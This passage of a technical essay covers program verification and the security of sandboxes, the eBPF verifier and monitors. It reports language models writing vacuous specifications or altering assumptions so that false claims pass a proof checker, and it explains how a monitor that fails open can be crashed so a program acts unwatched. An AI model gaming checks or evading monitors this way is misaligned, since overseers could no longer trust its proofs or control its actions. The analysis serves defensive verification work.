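The experiment probably overstates how much written invariants would help in practice. Each model received the one invariant that the code violated, which also narrowed the search. A real library's documentation would list many invariants, and the code would satisfy most of them. Even so, writing them down takes little effort, because the author needs to know them anyway. A model that writes `Buffer` can state the type's invariant in a comment above the definition. A reviewer can then check `grow` against that invariant instead of reconstructing it from `get`.

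### A wildcard that passed the check

A comment that states an invariant can be wrong or out of date and mislead the reviewer, as in RustMizan. An assertion, which is code that checks the invariant while the program runs, is safer because a test can show that the invariant fails. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) built an auditor on this idea in *Code-Augur* and explain it with a bug that an AI agent missed.

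The bug is in Little CMS, a C library that converts images between colour systems. A pixel format must have as many channels as the colour system it belongs to, such as three for red, green and blue or one for grey. Little CMS checks this indirectly by comparing colour model names, since formats with the same model normally have the same number of channels. But one model, `PT_ANY`, is a wildcard, for which the check reports a match without comparing anything.

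An attacker can therefore supply a colour profile that uses the wildcard and declares 13 channels where the library expects one. Nothing fails at this point, because the library only stores two numbers that don't match. Later, a function in another file uses the 13 to read from a four-byte buffer and runs past its end. As with `grow`, the mistake and the bad read are in different places.

The agent read the check, reasoned about the usual case and concluded that the code was secure. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay on the same bug, points out that a fuzzer would probably miss it too, because a random input would have to pass several earlier checks and nothing signals that the mismatch matters. The agent could run programs, but agents normally do this to confirm a suspected bug, and this one had no suspected bug to confirm. Luo and colleagues argue that a clean audit is therefore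 hard to trust, because nobody has tested the assumptions behind it.

Code-Augur requires the agent to write down its assumption as an assertion whenever it judges code to be secure. For Little CMS, the assertion is `fmt.channels == cs.channels`. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes the assertion fail, which is easier than reaching the crash because the two channel counts differ much earlier. A failure reveals either a bug or a mistaken assumption, which the agent corrects. The team chose a fuzzer because a second language model would tend to overlook the same cases as the first.

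On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis, the system that won a US government competition in automated bug-finding. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

The assertions stay in the source code after the audit. In gpsd, a program that processes satellite positioning data, Code-Augur had added an assertion that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of an array. When maintainers found an overflow, they limited the number in one function that used it. After this partial repair, a sanitizer reported nothing, but the assertion still failed because about ten other parts of the program were copying unchecked numbers from incoming data.

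The essay warns that a model that misunderstands the code will write its misunderstanding into the assertions, and that the invariants models currently infer are mostly simple, such as limits on array indices. A true assertion can also be too weak. In `Buffer`, a check that the length is at most the capacity would catch `grow` on a full buffer but miss it on a half-full one. No ordinary assertion could catch the half-full case, because the length is the program's only record of which bytes it has filled.

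## Machine-checked proofs of particular programs

A proof covers all inputs, whereas a fuzzer tests only those it generates. A proof can also catch the half-full buffer, because it can refer to facts the running program doesn't record, such as which bytes contain data. RustBelt proved such facts about libraries rewritten in a model language, but other tools work on the code that people compile and run.

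A proof about one function needs a specification with two parts. The precondition describes the state before the call, and the postcondition describes the result and the state afterwards. The notation {P} f {Q} stands for the claim that if P holds, f runs without undefined behaviour and Q holds when it returns. With the reading of `Buffer` used earlier, a good specification of `get` is

```text
{ Buffer(p, n, c) }  get(i)  { Buffer(p, n, c), and the result is
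                               Some(bᵢ) if i < n, otherwise None }
```

The precondition sets no limit on i, because `get` is a safe function and its callers may pass any number.

### Bounded search and unbounded proof

Kani, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), searches exhaustively, within a limit, for inputs that make a check fail. The programmer writes a harness, a short function that calls the code with symbolic inputs, which stand for every value of their type. Kani reports any failing values it finds as a counterexample.

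*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `strlen`, which counts the characters in a C string up to the zero byte that ends it. The paper's harness supplies an array of 32 arbitrary bytes. One run of Kani covers all 2²⁵⁶ such arrays, far more than any fuzzer could try, but it would miss a fault that appears only in longer strings.

The harness also determines which calls Kani checks. A harness that fills a four-byte `Buffer`, calls `grow` and then calls `get` with an arbitrary index would expose the bad read, but one that only calls `get` on a correct buffer would not.

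VeriFast, the separation-logic verifier described earlier, has no limit on size. A linked list, for example, has this definition:

```text
list(p)  =  p is null,  or  p ↦ (v, q) ∗ list(q)
```

A list is either empty or an item, containing a value and the address of the next item, followed by another list in separate memory. This definition covers lists of any length. For a loop that walks along the list, the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that should hold before every iteration. VeriFast checks that the invariant holds at the start and that an arbitrary iteration preserves it, so it holds after any number of iterations. Finding the invariant is often the hard part of the proof. Recent versions of Kani also accept loop invariants.

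### The standard library contest

The Rust Foundation and AWS launched a contest in November 2024 to prove that Rust's standard library is free of undefined behaviour. They divided the work into challenges, each with a target, success criteria and a cash reward. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reported the results in September 2026.

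The library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of which have a formal contract. They also wrote more than 50 VeriFast proofs. Growth in hand-written contracts levelled off around October 2025, with only a small part of the library covered.

The Kani team then built Autoharness, which finds every function it can handle and generates a harness that calls it with symbolic inputs. This produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed. The passes correspond to roughly a third of the library's functions. They cover four kinds of undefined behaviour:

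- access outside a block of memory
- use of a null or dangling pointer
- use of uninitialised memory
- arithmetic overflow in unsafe contexts

Data races, aliasing violations and invalid values are not on this list. A function that passed could therefore still contain an incorrect claim of thread safety, the kind of bug that made up more than half of those Rudra found.

The Rust Foundation cautions that some passes are weaker evidence than others, partly because of the kind of function each harness calls. Of the generated harnesses, 4,645 call unsafe functions and 1,126 call safe functions that contain unsafe code. The other 10,977, about two-thirds, call safe functions that contain no unsafe code. The compiler already prevents most undefined behaviour in those, so a pass adds little. Such functions can still break an invariant that another function relies on, as `grow` does. A harness that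 called only `grow` might report that doubling the length can overflow, but it would find no invalid memory access.

A generated harness also has no specification of its own, so it can show that a function has no undefined behavior during the call, but not that it returns the right result or leaves its data in a state that other functions can rely on. The 694 hand-written contracts are stronger evidence in this respect, provided they state the right conditions.

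The 4,778 harnesses that did not pass are not a count of bugs either. An unsafe function that reads through a pointer will fail if the harness passes it an arbitrary address, even though the function's safety contract forbids such calls. Someone has to write that contract as a precondition before the result can show whether the function has a bug.

### 239 proofs about compiled programs

Anthropic and the software verification company Theorem used existing tests instead of writing new specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing important open-source software.

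Each fuzz test is a small program that passes a block of bytes to a library and counts a crash as a failure. The team restated the expected outcome as a claim about the compiled program B:

```text
for every input x smaller than 64 MB,  B run on x exits normally
```

Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, the small core that checks each step, verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions under these conditions:

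- The program is a single-threaded binary for RISC-V processors, with all its libraries built in.
- The operating system behaves like the team's model of Linux.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory.
- The input is smaller than 64 MB.

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years, but it established much more, namely that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

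OpenNET reports that Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These bugs are good evidence that covering every input matters in practice, since the same test programs had already run under fuzzers. If a program needed a repair before Claude could prove the claim, the proof applies to the repaired version, and users of the old version don't benefit until they update.

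Verifying compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The proof is about the instructions the compiler produced, so neither a hole in the borrow checker nor an optimisation that relies on a broken aliasing rule can invalidate it. The method also applies to any programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reasons for a similar project on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. That project has proved how one complete 64-bit program behaves as a Linux process. Each proof covers a single binary, so compiling the source for another processor or with another compiler version requires a new proof.

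The proofs cover every input below the size limit, but only one caller per entry point, while soundness requires a claim about all callers. The `ssh2` binding frees its text on the second call, so a proof about a test program that calls the function once would succeed despite the bug. Fuzz tests can't cover all the programs that other people will write either.

### How a worthless proof passes

In Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the case for letting models write proofs is that invented nonsense does no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would then prefer proved AI code to handcrafted code. The argument is right about proofs, but a checker can't reject a bad specification. A claim {P} f {Q} becomes easier to prove as P becomes stricter and Q becomes looser, and `get` shows how far this can go:

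| Precondition | Postcondition | A wrong `get` that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer(p, n, c) and i < n | the correct one | one that tests `i <= len`, and so reads past the data when i = n |
| Buffer(p, n, c) and n > c | the correct one | any version at all, because no buffer meets both conditions |
| Buffer(p, n, c) | the result is None, or i < n | one that always returns None |

The first precondition would be acceptable for an unsafe function, whose callers must read its contract. In a safe function, it makes callers responsible for a condition they don't know about. A reviewer can therefore check that a safe function's precondition assumes only the type's invariant and what the argument types guarantee.

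Even the good specification of `get` assumes the invariant Buffer(p, n, c), so it protects callers only if every other function in the module, including `grow`, preserves that invariant.

### Specifications written by models

Wang and colleagues' system, KaPilot, uses language models to write the contracts that Kani needs for unsafe functions. The models write each contract from the documentation, without seeing the function's code. The team reasoned that a model that reads faulty code tends to write a specification that the faulty code satisfies.

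One agent extracts a list of safety requirements, following references to the documentation of related functions. A second writes the contract, and a third checks it against the list. Kani then checks the function against the contract. If that check fails, the failure and any counterexample go back to the model.

To detect impossible preconditions, KaPilot adds the postcondition `false` and runs Kani again. No execution can satisfy `false`, so the check should fail. If it still passes, no execution reached the end of the function, and the original pass was vacuous. This test would catch the second row of the `get` table but not the other two. KaPilot also generates multiple contracts and tries to combine the weakest precondition with the strongest postcondition.

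Wang and colleagues tested KaPilot on 54 standard library functions that already had expert-written contracts. Two team members compared each result with the expert version by hand. They counted a result as good if its precondition was no stricter and its postcondition no looser.

| Model | Passed Kani, of 54 | Good | Passed but not good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 43 | 28 | 15 |
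| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 34 | 16 |

GPT-5's contracts passed for 88.9% of the functions, but were as good as the experts' for only 57.4%. With each model, about a third of the contracts that passed were not good enough. On another 70 unsafe functions from popular libraries, the best pass rate was 71.4%, but the share of good contracts is unknown because no experts had written any for comparison. All three models date from 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, but Kani would still not detect which of the passing contracts were inadequate.

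A much wider gap appears in Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reran a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition at all. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. (That second test is strict, since a good postcondition need not refer to a separate definition.)

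Vempaty and colleagues blame this on summarizing the method by Dafny's acceptance rate alone, not on the method itself. The example in the prompt had no postcondition and listed expected outputs instead. Dafny assumes these outputs are correct during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. A reader of "99.1% verified" would therefore think the method had proved results that it had only assumed.

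Requiring a link to the specification does not guarantee a correct program either. Vempaty and colleagues' own system enforces such a link, but on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

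Models can also make a false claim provable by changing its assumptions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the step into Lean, a proof assistant, but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The researchers found silent changes of this kind in every specially trained translation model they tested. The models that were best at translating correct statements made the most changes of this kind.

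Tolmach and Klaus cite another agent whose Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5%. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A second model can therefore help review specifications, but it can't replace a person who knows what the program is for.

A proof can also be about a model that doesn't match the program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies consistent, it produced essentially the textbook version of the protocol. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, likewise warns that an implementation can diverge from a verified model. Its proofs about the C++ code itself are more informative, and one exposed undefined behaviour that an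 ordinary review by Claude had missed.

A specification is safer if it comes from a source the model can't change. Anthropic and Theorem used existing fuzz tests. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. For Theorem's *lf-lean*, a project that translated proofs between two proof assistants, people defined once how to generate the specification for any source file, so the effort of checking specifications stays constant as the number of files grows.

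Checking that a proof establishes the intended result is easier in mathematics than in software. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A separate program could compare the final statement with the intended one. That statement fits on one line, and any mathematician can confirm that it is the right theorem. The specification of a sandbox may run to thousands of lines, so a missing condition would be much harder to notice.

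In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) adds that readers used to trust verified software partly because of the people who verified it. Proofs took years, and researchers would have damaged their reputations by proving something trivial. Now that models produce proofs in bulk, Keles wants every announcement to name the property proved and everything the proof relies on, instead of calling a program "formally verified".

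### Faults in the proof tools

A program with a correct specification and a valid proof can still fail because of something the proof relies on. The Ethereum Foundation lists these dependencies for its proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly. They include the official RISC-V processor model, the tools that translate the Rust code and that model into Lean, any later compilation, and the theorem's axioms and hypotheses.

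Fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean exposed a fault in this outer layer. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that a researcher used Claude to help with the fuzzing. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors or undefined behaviour. The fuzzing did expose two bugs that the proofs did not cover. According to the original post on kirancodes.me, one was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run. An overflow there could affect other Lean programs, including ones with flawless proofs.

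In the experiment, the verified part survived an attack that would probably break much ordinary C code. Once proofs have removed the errors from a library, the remaining ones are in the runtime, the translator and the model of the machine. These have seldom been verified, so they are the next places to look.

Verifiers can also be flawed. RefinedRust and Verus do not account for Rust's aliasing rules, and VERT's released code never ran the comparison on which its reported successes were based.

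Errors in a proof checker's kernel would be worse, because a model could use such an error to prove anything. Kernels are small, and Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the kernel. That confidence rests largely on decades in which people wrote the proofs and weren't trying to exploit the checker. A model that submits millions of lines and retries after every rejection is in effect searching for whatever the kernel will accept. Keles notes that Lean users now discuss this possibility when a new AI proof appears and increasingly validate such proofs with a separate tool called comparator.

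## Bugs found in sandboxes, code verifiers and monitors

A sandbox has much the same job as a proof checker's kernel. It must block everything harmful from a source that may retry after each rejection. Its safety guarantee usually depends on one invariant, which many lines of code can break.

### Sandboxes for programs and for whole machines

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and servers use to run code they do not trust. A runtime translates the program into machine code and gives it a region of memory. The invariant is that every read and write stays inside that region.

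In the usual version of the format, a program addresses memory by adding a constant offset o to an index i. Each has 32 bits, so

i + o < 2³² + 2³² = 2³³ bytes, or 8 GiB

On a 64-bit processor, the runtime can reserve slightly more than 8 GiB of addresses from the start of the region and leave the unused ones without memory behind them. It can then omit the bounds checks, because the processor stops any access to an empty address. This works only if every index fits in 32 bits. If the runtime's compiler leaves stray bits in the upper half of a 64-bit register, the index can exceed 2³² and the access can land outside the reserved addresses.

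The runtime's interface to its host can also be unsound. In November 2025 the developers of Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime written in Rust, fixed a bug (CVE-2025-64345) that let host code treat memory shared between WebAssembly threads as ordinary memory. Safe Rust code could then read bytes while another thread was changing them, which is a data race and therefore undefined behaviour. The fixed version no longer lets host code create shared memory through the type meant for ordinary memory.

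A virtual-machine monitor runs an entire guest operating system and, despite its name, mainly confines the guest rather than watching it. Small ones, such as Amazon's Firecracker, imitate only a few devices. To read from its disk, the guest sends an address a and a length n, and the monitor copies the data there. The invariant is that the monitor touches only the guest's own memory, which has size M. A correct check tests n ≤ M first and then a ≤ M − n. The simpler test, a + n ≤ M, can wrongly pass if the sum exceeds the largest 64-bit number and wraps round to a small one. The monitor must also use a private copy of both numbers, since the guest may change the originals after the test.

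The trusted computing base also includes the programs around the virtual-machine monitor. Firecracker's "jailer", for example, adds a layer of confinement before the guest starts. In January 2026 Amazon fixed a bug in the jailer, CVE-2026-1386. While copying a file at start-up, the jailer could follow a symbolic link that another user of the host had planted and overwrite a file outside the intended directory. Rust's memory safety did not prevent this bug, just as it did not prevent the file-name races in uutils.

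### How the eBPF verifier tracks numbers

eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what other programs do. They run with the kernel's own privileges, so a stray memory access can reach anything in the kernel. Yu (2026), in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, explains that Linux's original packet filter checked every load as it ran. Since 2014 a verifier has instead checked each eBPF program once, when somebody loads it.

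The verifier can't try every input. It steps through the code and records, for each register (a slot in the processor that holds one number), a range that should contain every value the register could have in a real run. That containment is the invariant. Each rule for updating ranges must preserve it. For addition, this means that

if x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies in the range computed for the sum

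Suppose a program takes a byte from outside, keeps its lowest four bits, adds 5, and uses the result to index an array of 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15. Suppose also that the verifier's rule for addition has a bug that leaves the value's range unchanged.

| Step | Real values of the index | Range under a correct rule | Range under the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the lowest four bits | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
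| add 5 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 | 0 to 15 |
| read that slot | up to 20 | verifier rejects the program | verifier accepts the program |

The faulty verifier's last step is correct, because a range of 0 to 15 fits 16 slots, but the range itself is wrong. If the four bits are all ones, the index is 20, and the program reads the fifth slot past the end of the array. The kernel doesn't check the index again, because the verifier is meant to make such checks unnecessary. One bad rule is enough to allow this read, even if every other rule is correct.

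A rule that produced the range 0 to 40 would also be wrong, but it would only make the verifier reject good programs, whose authors would complain. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, describe the same asymmetry in Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations. False alarms are easy to test for because somebody can examine each one, but testing for missed alarms is much harder because it requires inputs known to be wrong. Regehr and Livinskii made some by slightly altering random functions, running both versions, and keeping the pairs whose results differed.

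One real bug in the eBPF verifier was subtler than the faulty addition. A processor stores −8 and 2⁶⁴ − 8 as the same 64 bits, and a program can compare those bits as signed numbers (which may be negative) or as unsigned ones. In 2016 the verifier kept a single range for both readings. In a program Yu shows, it derived a minimum of 0 for a register from an unsigned comparison and a maximum of 1 from a signed one. Each bound was correct for its own reading, but the verifier wrongly merged them into the range 0 to 1. The register could still hold −8, which passes both comparisons because it is huge when read as unsigned and below 1 when read as signed.

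The 2017 repair gave each register a signed and an unsigned range. In 2020 the developers added separate ranges for the lower 32 bits, because programmers often store a length in a 32-bit variable and the verifier was rejecting correct programs that did so. Each register then needed eight limits, plus two numbers that recorded which individual bits were known. Keeping the eight limits consistent took 327 lines of code.

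Linux 7.2, in 2026, replaced the eight limits with two arcs, one for the full register and one for its lower half. All 2⁶⁴ values sit on a circle, on which the largest unsigned number is next to 0. The values from −8 to 1 form one arc that starts at −8 and has length 9, so the verifier no longer has to split them. To add two registers, it adds the starting points and the lengths:

start(x + y) = start(x) + start(y)

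length(x + y) = length(x) + length(y)

as long as the total length is less than a full turn. The 327 lines shrank to two. Before the kernel accepted the change, CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, had proved four basic operations on arcs correct, including addition. This is a good target for a proof, as the specification fits on one line and the developers can state it without reference to the code.

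### More than 100 soundness bugs

In December 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 100 soundness bugs in the verifier. According to Faisal, Claude found them using the informal proof method from Anthropic's search for logic bugs.

Only one of the bugs, CVE-2026-98041, is described in any detail. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian news report, traces it to the rule that a valid pointer is never null. A pointer is null only if all 64 of its bits are zero, but the verifier also applied the rule to 32-bit comparisons. The lower 32 bits of a non-null pointer can all be zero, as they are in the number 2³², so the verifier let through a dangerous read that a local user could have used to gain higher privileges. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2020. Antipov reports that the kernel's developers have received all of Claude's findings and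 have been releasing fixes for months.

Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026), a digest of kernel changes, lists 26 commits from early September that repair the verifier. It does not attribute them to Claude's reports, but they give an idea of how many separate conditions the verifier has to keep true:

| What the verifier must ensure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| it marks a pointer as safe to follow only if the pointer cannot be null | comparing two pointers could erase the "may be null" mark |
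| a field reserved for kernel pointers contains one | the verifier accepted arbitrary numbers there |
| it ignores a branch only if no run can take it | the prediction for some 32-bit comparisons was wrong |
| it skips a path only if an earlier check covers it | the record of which values mattered was incomplete |

A program with 30 independent branches has about a billion paths, so the verifier stops following a path when it reaches a point it has already checked and the possible states there are a subset of those it checked before. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* describes the verifier getting this comparison wrong for registers whose values differ by a known constant. If one register holds 0 to 8 and a second is always 8 more, a test that limits the first to at most 3 also limits the second to at most 11. But if the verifier wrongly identifies which registers are linked, it can treat a new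 state as covered when it is not, and skip code that it needed to check.

These repairs came after the switch to arcs, since the developers were already testing Linux 7.3 by September. The four proofs covered arithmetic on ranges, but most of the repaired faults were in other parts of the verifier. Proving the arithmetic was still worthwhile, but saying "the verifier's core operations are proved" would misrepresent its safety.

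A soundness bug means that the verifier accepts some program it should reject, but that program may be hard to turn into an attack, so the figure of 100 is not a count of ways to take over a computer. The risk also depends on who may load programs. According to Kernel Dispatch, unprivileged programs could exploit some of the September faults, whereas Red Hat rated its bug only moderate because its systems reserve eBPF for the administrator. On a system with that restriction, most of these bugs give an attacker little beyond what an administrator's account already provides. A system that accepts eBPF programs from AI agents or paying customers lacks this protection.

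The bugs are also evidence about human programmers. Specialists built most of the verifier over 12 years and knew that attackers would study it. At least one flaw went unnoticed for six years, and dates from before AI models wrote much kernel code. (That has changed. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* says that the BPF code recently had more AI-written fixes than bug reports.)

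One possible defence is to check again while the program runs. *Adding KASAN support to eBPF* (Lothoré, 2026) describes work to extend the kernel's address sanitizer to eBPF programs. In the example above, the sanitizer could report the access to slot 20 even though the verifier had accepted it. The sanitizer reserves an eighth of the memory and slows the system noticeably, so it suits test machines better than production ones.

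Yu mentions a more radical idea, in which a program outside the kernel works out the ranges and submits them with a certificate. The kernel would only have to check the certificate, much as Coq checks proofs without trusting whatever produced them. If the checker was correct, a bug in the analysis would lead to a rejected certificate instead of a stray memory access.

### Isolation that rests on Rust's types

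Some research systems rely on the Rust compiler instead of a verifier to isolate untrusted code. RedLeaf, an experimental operating system, isolates parts of its kernel this way so that it can recover if one of them crashes. The parts exchange data by transferring ownership or lending a read-only reference. RedLeaf's invariant is that no part changes data it has borrowed, so after a crash the kernel has to clean up only what the crashed part owned.

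Sesame protects private data in web applications. It puts each sensitive item into a container with private fields, together with a policy on who may see the item. Its invariant is that only Sesame's own functions touch the contents.

Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026), who include several of Sesame's creators, show in *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* that ordinary, sound Rust code breaks both invariants. They argue that Rust guarantees only the absence of undefined behaviour. They call the privacy of private fields and the immutability of data behind a read-only reference incidental properties. The compiler enforces these properties in purely safe code, but unsafe code can violate them and still be sound. `Mutex`, for example, exists to let threads change data through shared references.

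For RedLeaf, the team wrote a scheduler, the component that decides which thread runs next, with no unsafe code of its own. It shared the list of waiting threads with the kernel through `RefCell`, a standard container that allows changes through a read-only reference and checks at run time that they do not conflict. If the scheduler crashes after taking a thread off the list, that thread never runs again, because the kernel does not undo the change. The kernel's design assumes that the scheduler cannot make such a change.

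In Sesame's case, the cause was a library for turning data into text. It uses unsafe code to copy private fields, because programmers often need to log types that other people wrote and that have no function for this. An application that used the library on a form with a protected answer wrote the answer to its log. The team ran the code in Miri and confirmed that it was sound. Sesame had a partial defence: it scrambled the data's address so that a careless library would print only a meaningless number. But this made operations take about twice as long in small benchmarks, and it would not prevent code from swapping a strict policy for a lenient one.

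Banning the `unsafe` keyword does not solve the problem. If the ban covers only the untrusted component, the component can still call libraries that contain unsafe code, as both examples did. If it also covers the libraries, hardly any practical program passes. An earlier survey that Tiffany and colleagues cite found that more than half of the 500 most used Rust packages call unsafe code, even excluding the standard library.

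The team confirmed similar violations in five other systems. One of them, Rex, is an alternative to eBPF that relies on Rust instead of a verifier. It forbids functions that leak resources, but checks only the top-level program, not its libraries. Rex therefore has the same problem as `thread::scoped`, whose safety depended on destructors running, which Rust does not guarantee.

Tiffany and colleagues propose that each system state exactly which property it needs, and for which data. Their prototype, Sniffer, then searches a program and its libraries for unsafe operations that could break that property. For the Sesame application it narrowed the search as follows:

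| What to inspect | Places in the code |
|---|---|
| every unsafe region in the program and its libraries | 33,735 |
| only those the application can reach | 9,982 |
| only those that could open a protected container | 12 |

One of the 12 was the real leak, and the other 11 were false alarms. An auditor can carefully read 12 places, but not 33,735. The team tested RedLeaf only on short excerpts, so the result for a whole operating system could be worse. The method also relies on a developer who wants to find violations and will honestly judge which warnings are false alarms. If the code's author were hostile, the system would have to decide all 12 cases by itself.

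The finding means that a RedLeaf system's isolation could fail even if RustBelt's theorem held for every library in it, because the theorem is about soundness, which is a weaker property than the system needs.

### Firmware that checks other firmware

Caliptra is an open-source security component for processor chips, with firmware written in Rust. It checks that other firmware is genuine before the chip runs it, and reports a fingerprint of what it checked so that outsiders can verify the machine. The invariant is that the chip runs the same firmware that passed the check.

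NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes how versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 could break it. During an update, Caliptra did not confirm that the new firmware was in the memory area set aside for it. If the firmware was in an unprotected area, another part of the chip could change it after Caliptra checked it and before it was loaded. Caliptra would still report the fingerprint of the version it had verified. The entry dates from August 2026, and in December Anthropic listed the flaw among those Claude had found. Caliptra's developers have fixed the flaw, which they rated medium (5.6 out of 10) because an attacker would already need control of another processor on the chip.

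This is the same gap between check and use as in `join` and the uutils races. The false report makes it worse, because anyone who relies on the fingerprint will trust the compromised machine more than they would have without a report.

*Verify the Verifier* (Houngninou, 2026) offers some evidence from hardware on how often normal testing would miss such a fault. It inserted 564 bugs into four components of OpenTitan, another open-source security chip. The test suite, which compares the design with a reference model, passed 68 of the faulty designs even though the tests had exercised the fault. With help from a language model that compared the recorded runs with the specification, the paper confirmed that 41 of these, or about 7% of all the inserted bugs, violated it. Inserted bugs may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the percentage doesn't transfer directly to Caliptra.

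### What is lost when a monitor fails

A monitor watches a program and raises an alarm or blocks an action. A failed sandbox may let the program out, but a monitor may fail without any visible sign, because the program keeps working and only the alarms stop.

Monitors can crash like any other software, for instance through a panic in Rust. In July 2025 Wasmtime's developers fixed CVE-2025-53901, a mistake in tracking open files that let a sandboxed program make its host panic. The program could not escape the sandbox this way, but the panic stopped everything else in the host process, including any monitor running there. Failures in C code can be worse. OSV's *CVE-2026-53032* (2026) records that the eBPF verifier could follow a null pointer while examining a program. A developer had rearranged the code so that it looked up a value's type record before checking that the value was a pointer,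 and a plain number has no such record.

What happens next depends on the code that consults the monitor. The following line is a made-up example:

```rust
let allowed = monitor.check(&action).unwrap_or(true);
```

If `check` returns an error, perhaps because the monitor has stopped, `allowed` becomes `true` and the action goes ahead. This is called failing open. Changing `true` to `false` would make the monitor fail closed. Both versions are safe Rust, and Miri reports no errors in either.

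If a monitor fails closed, anyone who can crash it can halt all the work it supervises, so operators are tempted to let it fail open. Suppose a monitor that fails open catches 95% of forbidden actions when it runs, and runs 99.9% of the time. It would catch about 94.9% overall if crashes and forbidden actions were unrelated. But a program that can crash the monitor can do so first and then act unmonitored, however high the average uptime.

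A monitor that shares memory with the program it watches may also keep running while reading records that the program has overwritten. Many security monitors for Linux are eBPF programs. In *shirudo*, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki propose treating these monitors as part of the trusted computing base, loading them early at start-up and protecting them even from the administrator. If the verifier wrongly accepts another eBPF program, that program may be able to change what the monitors read.

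Data can be out of date even when no one has tampered with it. In *blitmus*, Mohan (2026) ran a test in which two processor cores each set a flag and then read the other's. In 46.3% of 41 million runs on an Arm machine, both cores found the other's flag still unset, because each had read memory before its own write was visible to the other. A barrier instruction prevents this, and the problem never occurred with one in place. But in eBPF programs, a compiler bug had replaced the barrier with an instruction that lacked this effect, and about one in seven runs of a stress test on Arm went wrong. Every functional test had passed. A monitor that relied on such flags for coordination could miss events even if its source code was correct.

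Finally, a monitor can run exactly as written and still enforce the wrong rule. Linux's Bluetooth code filters the commands that unprivileged programs may send. According to Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline update* (2026), a command number has ten bits, but the filter used only the lowest seven. The 1,024 possible numbers therefore shared 128 entries, so permitting one command also permitted seven other numbers. The fix rejects any number that the filter cannot represent.

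GCVE's *CVE-2026-31424* describes a similar confusion in the kernel's packet filter. The filter identifies processing stages by number and checks that a rule runs only at the stages its author designed it for. One network protocol numbers its stages differently, so that 1 means outgoing traffic there and incoming traffic elsewhere. The check therefore passed when the numbers matched, even though the stages differed. In Caliptra, a command that unlocks debugging requires a signed token, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), the firmware did not check that the token was for that particular device.

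The Bluetooth and packet filters are written in C and Caliptra in Rust, but the language made no difference to these mistakes. The compiler can check that a value is a token, but not whose token it is. Drescher (2026) observes in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* that security researchers are turning to logic bugs as memory-safe languages spread.

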